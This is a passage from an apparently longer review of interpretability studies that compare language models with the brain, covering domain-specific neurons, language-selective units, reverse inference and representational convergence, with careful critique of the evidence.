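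### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues at MIT got much clearer results with a different approach in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each item was a pair of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "The keys on the table" (answer "are") and "The key on the table" (answer "is").

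They used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the right answer:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and a gradient of 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron whose activation goes from 9 to 1 but has no influence on the verb scores 0. This is an advantage over a localizer, which would rank the second neuron higher.

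For each task, the team kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that two tasks typically shared about 23% of their neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

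The sets are less separate than this comparison suggests, because even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than the roughly 0.1% expected for two random sets of this size. Some of this overlap may occur because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers.

To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and altered them while the model did another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of the second task. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

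| Neurons from | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This result is close to a double dissociation for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. The main text says the pattern holds for each domain individually, but the supplement shows that the difference for social reasoning is not statistically significant (p = 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other).

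The procedure is also harsher than a lesion because it inserts information that points to the wrong answer, whereas brain damage only removes information. Setting the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to their average values instead lowered scores within each domain by only 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning, 1.8 for physical reasoning and 1.9 for social reasoning. These drops were still larger than those in other domains, so the specialisation remains, but the model kept most of its performance without these neurons.

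Han and colleagues' language neurons seem quite different from AlKhamissi's language units. The team silenced the top 5% of the language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B and asked the model why a rubber band left in a hot car behaves differently from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Silencing the physical-reasoning neurons instead left the grammar intact but made the physics wrong. This is a single example, but it contrasts sharply with "foolfoolfool". Han's neurons help the model choose between "is" and "are", whereas the model can't process text at all without AlKhamissi's units.

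### Shared wording and shared format

Tasks in the same domain resemble each other in ways that have little to do with the ability they test. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, in which two solved examples precede the question and the answer is one of two labels, such as "floats" or "sinks". Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural. Given the finding in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), these tasks might share neurons for agreement even if there is no wider set of neurons for language.

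Han and colleagues tested whether similar wording could explain the clusters. They measured prompt similarity in four ways and sorted the tasks again using each measure. Sorting by neuron overlap had scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains. Sorting by averaged static word embeddings scored 0.36, and sorting by whole-sentence embeddings scored 0.39. Similar wording therefore explains some of the grouping, but not all of it.

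They also used a regression to test whether being in the same domain predicted neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with all four similarity measures, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the three simpler measures. An even better measure might reduce it further. None of the four directly measures whether two tasks have the same kind of answer or test the same contrast, such as singular against plural.

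As another control, the team ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the others. Its neurons separated language from the rest, but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. The prompts alone are therefore not enough to produce the clusters. Their format could still have an effect, because a model that doesn't use a template won't have neurons for using it. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a question, so it may have made little use of the examples in the prompt.

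Shared format is least convincing as an explanation for the overlap among formal reasoning tasks, because sums in digits and sums in words used many of the same neurons, as did mathematics and computer code. It is more plausible for physical reasoning. Three of the nine social tasks, like the physical tasks, put two solved examples before the question, so researchers could check whether these three overlap more with the physical tasks than the other six do. A better test would be to pose each physical question in several formats.

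The social tasks are also limited as evidence about other minds, because most of them ask about emotions, relationships or right and wrong, such as whether someone who has just won a competition feels joyful or sad. Only one asks what a character believes, and in that task the character has direct evidence, such as seeing a candle inside a bakery. None is a standard false-belief task. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have not been checked against brain activity, so the assignment of tasks to human brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

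Hanna and colleagues tested five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on a more varied set of tasks. Five tasks involved linguistic form, such as agreement and the plurals of invented words, and five required facts or reasoning. For each task, they found a circuit, a small part of the network that keeps at least 85% of the model's performance when they replace all other activity with activity from a different prompt. The typical overlap was 15% between two language circuits and 11% between a language circuit and one of the others, so by this measure the models had no distinct language network.

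The same circuits looked more separate when the team ran one task through another task's circuit. They scored the result as

(circuit's performance − fully corrupted model's performance) / (intact model's performance − fully corrupted model's performance)

The median was 0.11 between language tasks and 0.14 between the other tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 across the two groups. Sorting the tasks by these scores put all the language tasks together. The two studies used different models and methods, but the choice of tasks probably affected the results too. Han and colleagues included several near-duplicates, such as three versions of determiner-noun agreement, which would raise the average overlap within a domain.

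### Neurons for Chinese and English

Wu and colleagues' audit looked for a double dissociation between two languages. They used 44 matched sentences in Chinese and English, 32 for choosing neurons and 12 for testing. After silencing the neurons that ranked highest for Chinese, they calculated

Chinese selectivity = rise in loss on Chinese text − rise in loss on English text

and did the reverse for English.

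Chinese selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose by 10.7 per token on a Chinese sentence but by only 0.5 on an English one. A rise of 10.7 means that the correct tokens became about 44,000 times less probable on average. Only five models also had significantly positive English selectivity and so showed a full double dissociation.

Wu and colleagues also added the two selectivities, and the sum was significantly positive in every model. This is a much weaker result than a double dissociation, because a strong effect in one language can make the sum positive even if there is no effect in the other. In Llama-3.1-70B, Chinese selectivity was 8.8 and English selectivity was −4.2, so the sum was 4.6 even though silencing the "English" neurons appeared to hurt Chinese more than English.

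The Chinese effect was smaller in the seven Qwen models (1.0 to 3.3) than in the other ten (4.6 to 9.8), a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and its models were probably trained on much more Chinese text. They may process Chinese with the same general-purpose neurons they use for English, while a model trained on less Chinese may depend more on a small, separate set.

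The same idea could explain why English neurons are hard to isolate. If most of a model's training text is English, the neurons that matter for English may be those that matter for everything. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) provides some support. In the attention blocks, the parameters specific to English and French overlapped more with each other, while those specific to Chinese were largely separate. Script is another possible explanation, since a neuron that helps produce Chinese characters would look selective for Chinese. Repeating the audit's experiment with English and French would help separate language from script.

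### Why the ranking changes the answer

The audit's main ranking multiplies a neuron's activation a by the gradient of the loss L. This estimates what silencing the neuron would do:

change in loss from setting a to 0 ≈ −a × ∂L/∂a

The team ranked neurons by the average size of this quantity, ignoring its sign. They then tried a second ranking, based on how much more active a neuron is in one language than in the other. Two invented neurons show how the rankings can disagree:

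| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on English | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Activation on Chinese | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gradient on English | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Difference in activation | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Estimated effect on English loss | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In a hypothetical model, activity in neuron A is a good sign that the text is English, but the model barely uses that neuron. Neuron B matters ten times as much for predicting English, but is almost as active on Chinese as on English. If B also matters for predicting Chinese, silencing it will damage both languages, so the damage won't be specific to English. Ranking neurons by importance can therefore select ones that the model needs more but that are less specific to one language.

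Wu and colleagues tested nine models with both rankings. With the activation ranking, Chinese and English selectivity were each significant in seven models. By these counts the asymmetry disappears, rather than "flips" as they say. The conclusion that Chinese has its own neurons and English doesn't therefore reflects the choice of ranking as much as the models themselves. With only 12 test sentences in each language, some results could also have gained or lost significance by chance.

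### How many divisions there are

The evidence that some specialisation exists is stronger than the evidence for where its boundaries lie. Han and colleagues found more overlap within domains than between them in all six models, and three ways of altering the neurons gave the same general pattern in the one model where they were compared. But the contrast depends on how many neurons count as important. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them. With the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as large (14.1% against 10.2%). The models therefore look less like a collection of modules and much more like a shared system as more neurons are included.

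The number of divisions also depends on the method. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped sparse autoencoder features by how they responded to a large collection of tasks, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. They tried between 10 and 300 groups and chose 270, which scored best on a combination of cluster quality and how well and how distinctly they could describe each cluster. Suppressing the groups they had linked to an ability reduced performance more than suppressing unrelated groups, but they had chosen those links partly by using the effects of interventions, so the test may have favoured the linked groups. Their 270 groups and Han and colleagues' four domains could both describe real structure at different levels of detail. But the four clusters match the four human networks partly because Han and colleagues chose tasks from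 four domains and set the sorting procedure to make four groups.

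## What a resemblance to the brain shows about a model's cognition

Suppose that a language model really does contain a compressed number line. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a sense of number, or even that it compares numbers the way people do. Papers rarely spell out the reasoning behind such a conclusion, but it goes roughly like this:

1. In people, structure S underlies capacity C.
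2. The model contains S.
3. Systems with the same structure tend to have the same function.
4. So the model probably has C, or exercises C as people do.

Showing that a model can compare numbers takes different evidence from showing how it compares them. To test whether it can, we can give it numbers to compare, and its internal structure hardly matters. Structure matters more for working out how, because two systems can reach the same answers by different methods and then disagree on untested questions.

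### Reverse inference

Brain imaging researchers have long argued about a similar step, which Poldrack calls reverse inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). A researcher sees that a region is active during a task and concludes that people used a certain mental process, because earlier studies found the region active when people used that process. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the region may also be active for other reasons. In a 2011 letter to *The New York Times*, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists objected to an article that had used activity in the insular cortex as evidence that people literally love their iPhones. Activity there can reflect several mental processes, and studies of decision-making link the region more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

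Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

Poldrack estimated the last two numbers for Broca's area, a region known for its role in language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). The ratio of these rates is about 2.3, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a task involved language should raise that to 69% after seeing the region active. By the usual convention, a ratio of this size is weak evidence. The ratio was 4.5 for a much smaller region around the same point and 1.7 for a larger one.

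The formula also applies to structures in a network. The key quantity is how often systems without the capacity also have the structure, which some of the controls described earlier help to estimate. Suppose 90% of networks that can navigate contain units resembling place cells, and so do 80% of networks that can't. Finding such units would multiply the odds that a network can navigate by only about 1.1. The real ratio could be about as low, given that image networks with random weights also contain such units. A more specific structure, like the hexagonal pattern of grid cells, is better evidence, much as Poldrack can infer more from activity in a small region than in a large one.

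The argument also requires S to underlie C in people, and the evidence for this is stronger for some parallels than for others. Brain damage provides causal evidence for the language network, but the human evidence described earlier for concept cells and number neurons is correlational. The mental number line was first proposed to explain response times.

### When two systems count as having the same structure

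Researchers can find almost any structure in almost any system if they can freely choose how to translate between the two. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this for causal abstraction, a way of showing that a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers using this method look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's internal states. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions every network can be mapped to every algorithm.

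Suppose, for example, that a network has a different activation for each number from 1 to 100, arranged in no particular order. A sufficiently complicated map can still send every activation to the correct place on a logarithmic line, because it can work as a lookup table with a hundred entries. The number line then comes from the map, since the network has only a hundred distinguishable states.

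Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, such as linear probes. This assumes that models encode information linearly, and if they don't, a linear map will miss real structure. But once researchers allow more complicated maps, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated the maps can be.

Even simple methods can give different results. AlQuabeh and colleagues found an almost logarithmic scale for numbers in Mistral-7B with one linear method, but no compression with another, in a different layer.

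Whether a model shares a feature with the brain depends partly on how the feature is described. "A unit that responds mainly to one person" fits both the Halle Berry cell and some neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, but "a cell that responds to her photograph and her printed name" excludes every neuron in a text-only model. A related philosophical debate concerns multiple realizability, the idea that very different physical systems can have the same mental state. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) discusses Bechtel and Mundale's well-known objection that scientists rely partly on function when deciding what counts as the same brain area. The paper replies that extending "brain area" to artificial networks would be a very different step. Even if we did extend it, the same "area" would then exist in very different forms, which is multiple realization again. Similarly, we can apply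 terms like "concept cell" and "cognitive map" to both brains and models, but that leaves open whether the two work alike.

### Slide rules, word counts and digits

Even if a structure in a model exactly matches one in the brain, the two may have different functions. A slide rule, for example, multiplies numbers by sliding one logarithmic scale along another. This adds two lengths, and since log a + log b = log ab, the total length marks the product. The scale is more exactly logarithmic than any that researchers have reported in a language model, and every answer depends on it. Reading errors also follow Weber's law. On a scale that runs from 1 to 10 over 25 cm, misreading a position by a quarter of a millimetre changes the number by about 0.23%, whether the number is near 2 or near 9.

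A slide rule has a logarithmic scale, depends on it, and produces human-like errors, but nobody thinks it has a sense of number. It can't tell how many apples are on a table or pick the larger of two piles, and it needs a person to read it. A system can therefore share these features with people while lacking nearly all the abilities that make up their number sense. Similarly, results with static embeddings suggest that a table of word counts contains a rough map of the world, but the table can't plan a route.

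A model can also compare numbers correctly without a number line. To compare two whole numbers, a program can check which has more digits and, if they are equally long, find the first digit from the left that differs. For 4,718 and 4,752 that is the tens digit, and 5 is larger than 1, so 4,752 is larger. This method always works, and it never places either number on a line. Comparing 1 and 2 would be no harder this way than comparing 1 and 9. Some models seem to represent digits separately, so they may do something like this. Conversely, a model with a number line may still compare badly, as Cacioli's models did with durations.

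Simple linear networks can compute the same function with different representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* also proves the reverse, that networks with similar representations can compute different functions. But it gives some support for inferring a network's function from its representations, because networks that have to keep working when their weights change slightly must use representations specific to their task. Brains probably face this requirement, since the connections between neurons change throughout life. It is less clear how far it constrains language models, whose weights stay fixed after training.

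### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and other early computers, running the start of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

They first removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games would still start. Removing a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. Each transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that job done. Someone who didn't know this might see that removing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

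Recording gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as a neuron can be tuned to brightness, although the transistors shown as examples in the paper had no direct role in setting that brightness. The average activity in parts of the chip also had a frequency spectrum like that of brain recordings. This resemblance is real, but it is not evidence that the chip and the brain share a function. The methods did have some success, since compressing the activity of all the transistors into six components recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

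Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain, and a language model differs from both. They also think removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can get closer to this with language models, for example by using pairs of prompts that differ in one word. They can also copy an activation from one prompt into another and predict which new answer should appear, a test that is much harder to pass by accident than a deletion test. The chip study therefore gives more reason to doubt evidence from tuning curves and deletions than to doubt causal tests in general.

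Deletion can also locate a function without explaining it. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. The ones with display problems all have damage to the video card, so she rightly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she doesn't know how the card works.

### Why brains and models might converge

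Slide rules and video-game chips may be unfair comparisons, because it isn't surprising that a simple tool shares one feature with a brain. Brains and language models both have to handle a very wide range of problems, and there may be few good ways to do that.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason given is that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple ones. Huh and colleagues extend the argument to brains, which also have to extract structure from sights and sounds.

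A structure that appears in both brains and models may reveal what a task demands. The efficient-coding explanation of the compressed number scale is one such argument. If it is correct, the resemblance is more than a coincidence, but brains and models could still have reached the same solution by different steps.

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many items were on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours were shared. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. They leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They acknowledge that AI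 developers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce some of the convergence.

#### How much agreement there is

Gröger and colleagues also found that wider networks get higher similarity scores on many measures even when they have nothing in common. Correcting for both this and the effect of searching through layers lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) then found that agreement about relations extends beyond close neighbours to the global arrangement, but that agreement about exact distances is much weaker. Vision and language models seem to agree to some extent about which things are alike, but much less about how alike they are.

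The agreement is also coarse. Among only 1,024 items, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of items to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same type kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in comparably large collections. Two models that both distinguish cars from other things may still organise cars differently, so that with more items available, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

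Koepke and colleagues also report that agreement with vision has levelled off in recent language models, at least when they measure ability by reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026) attribute this partly to the captions, which came from Wikipedia and were often short and noisy. With detailed captions written for the purpose, agreement correlated at 0.66 with performance on a general knowledge test across 21 language models, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. These results are good evidence that the trend continues, but they don't answer the objection about coarseness, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items at a time. Agreement between vision and language also remained well below agreement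 between models of the same type.

How well convergence explains a parallel with the brain depends on how detailed the parallel is. Convergence makes it unsurprising that brains and models both represent cats as more similar to dogs than to cars. It gives much less reason to expect them to share a precise scale or a particular type of cell.

#### Similar representations, different reasoning

Models can also represent a problem similarly and then process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. Their main measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later ones, where the models work towards an answer. Width can't easily explain the drop, because each model has the same width in all its layers. But the later layers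 also prepare each model's output tokens, so some of the drop may come from differences in vocabulary rather than reasoning.

Two of their other results need more caution. On average, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), but the pattern was reversed in mathematics. A probe trained on one model could also predict whether another model would answer correctly, and removing the relevant information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. They interpret this as shared information that the models hardly use. However, the probe was right 66% of the time, and always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so there was little shared information to remove. A model also has no obvious need to represent whether it will be right to answer a question. Finally, their untrained models were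 more similar to each other (0.864) than their trained ones (0.612), which is a good reason not to treat a high score on this measure as a sign of shared knowledge.

### Causal tests and the influence of human text

Interventions can provide evidence that similarity scores can't. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether directions that control one model also control another. For each word, they found the direction that most increases a language model's tendency to produce it. They did the same for the categories of image classifiers that had never seen text. They then fitted a rotation from one model's directions to the other's using some of the shared words, and tested it on words they had left out.

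The transfer worked both ways for all 437 pairs of a language model and a classifier. Adding a language model's rotated direction for an object to a classifier's activations multiplied the odds of that object by about 20, relative to the other categories. This is much better evidence of a shared structure that matters for behaviour than a correlation between distances, but the match is only partial. On the logarithmic scale that Murphy and Brostow used, the borrowed direction had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own, and a classifier's direction had 20% of the effect of the language model's own. Closely related categories shared about two-thirds of the increase, so much of what transferred was the general kind of object.

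Language models may also resemble human minds because they learn from text that people wrote. Writers mention small numbers more often than large ones, and they mention neighbouring cities together. These patterns come from human perception and interests, and a model that predicts the text well will reproduce them, even if its internal mechanisms are unlike the brain's.

This explanation partly applies to the image classifiers too. They were trained without text, but they learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named. Murphy and Brostow found no such match for vision models that had learned from images without labels, although those models' activations do resemble the activations of language models. They conclude that the match requires a model trained all the way to a meaningful output, such as a word or category. Since people supplied those words and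 categories, it is hard to tell how much of the shared structure comes from the world and how much from human ways of dividing it up.

The mathematics behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis leaves the same question open. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, certain networks learn representations in which the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant, the co-occurrence score that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months. *Reality and Practice* argues that the maths therefore describes convergence on a statistic of the data, and that the Platonic interpretation doesn't follow. The derivation also assumes that pictures and text contain exactly the same information, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. *An Ontology of Representations*, a forum post, suggests that models are converging on the statistics of the world at a human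 scale, which is less than objective reality but still worth studying.

A model trained on human text might pick up a resemblance to the brain from that text, whether or not it works like a brain. This weakens the case for a shared mechanism, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks a capacity, since people also learn much of what they know from others. The objection is weaker for models trained on artificial text, such as the walks and routes with arbitrary place names described earlier.

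### Five possible conclusions

A resemblance can support several conclusions of very different strength. For a number line, they would require roughly the following:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Decoding on held-out items that beats untrained networks, simpler cues and, for claims beyond word association, static embeddings | A probe recovers the size of new numbers among numbers of equal length |
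| The model uses it | A change within the normal range alters the output as predicted, and matched control changes don't | Moving 17 up the scale makes the model judge it larger than 20 |
| The computation is the same | The intermediate steps match, and tests rule out other methods | Errors depend on the ratio between the numbers, not on which digit differs |
| The capacity is the same | Success on the range of tasks that define the capacity in people | The model compares numerals, number words and described amounts, and makes sensible estimates |
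| The model has experiences | A well-supported theory of what produces experience, and evidence that the model meets its conditions | A number line alone provides none |

These conclusions don't always imply one another. A model could have the same capacity as a person but use a different computation. The program that compares digits does this for one small part of number sense. A model could also share a single step of the computation with people but lack most of the capacity.

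The phrase "same computation" is ambiguous. Jonas and Kording use a distinction from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio between the problem a system solves, the steps it takes, and the physical parts that carry them out. Brains and language models clearly differ in their physical parts, so the interesting question is whether they take the same steps. Human-like answers can't settle this. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that behaving like a person is necessary but not sufficient for a network to be a good model of human cognition.

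A better test is a case where two explanations predict different results. Henson (2006) recommends a similar method for brain imaging, called "forward inference", which uses qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between competing theories. When a language model compares two numbers, a researcher could change the activation for the tens digit of one of them. If the model compares digits separately, the change should affect the answer only when the comparison depends on the tens digit. If it compares positions on a number line, the change should affect the answer most when the numbers are close together, whichever digit distinguishes them.

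None of the four parallels bears directly on whether a model has experiences. The patient H.M. lost much of the brain region that contains concept cells, yet he could still perceive the world and talk about it, so a model's entity cells would be a strange place to look for signs of consciousness. A more relevant parallel is the "workspace" that some researchers describe in language models. Murphy and Brostow, whose method comes from that work, compare this workspace with global workspace theory, which holds that a central hub in the brain makes information available to many other processes. The theory's supporters think this explains consciousness. Even a close match would persuade only people who accept the theory and think it applies to machines.

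*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) asks whether completely different biological, cognitive or computational mechanisms can achieve the same outcome. We can test this for number comparison by checking the system's answers, but there is no agreed way to check whether a system has experiences. A model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence, because it learned to write from text in which people describe theirs.
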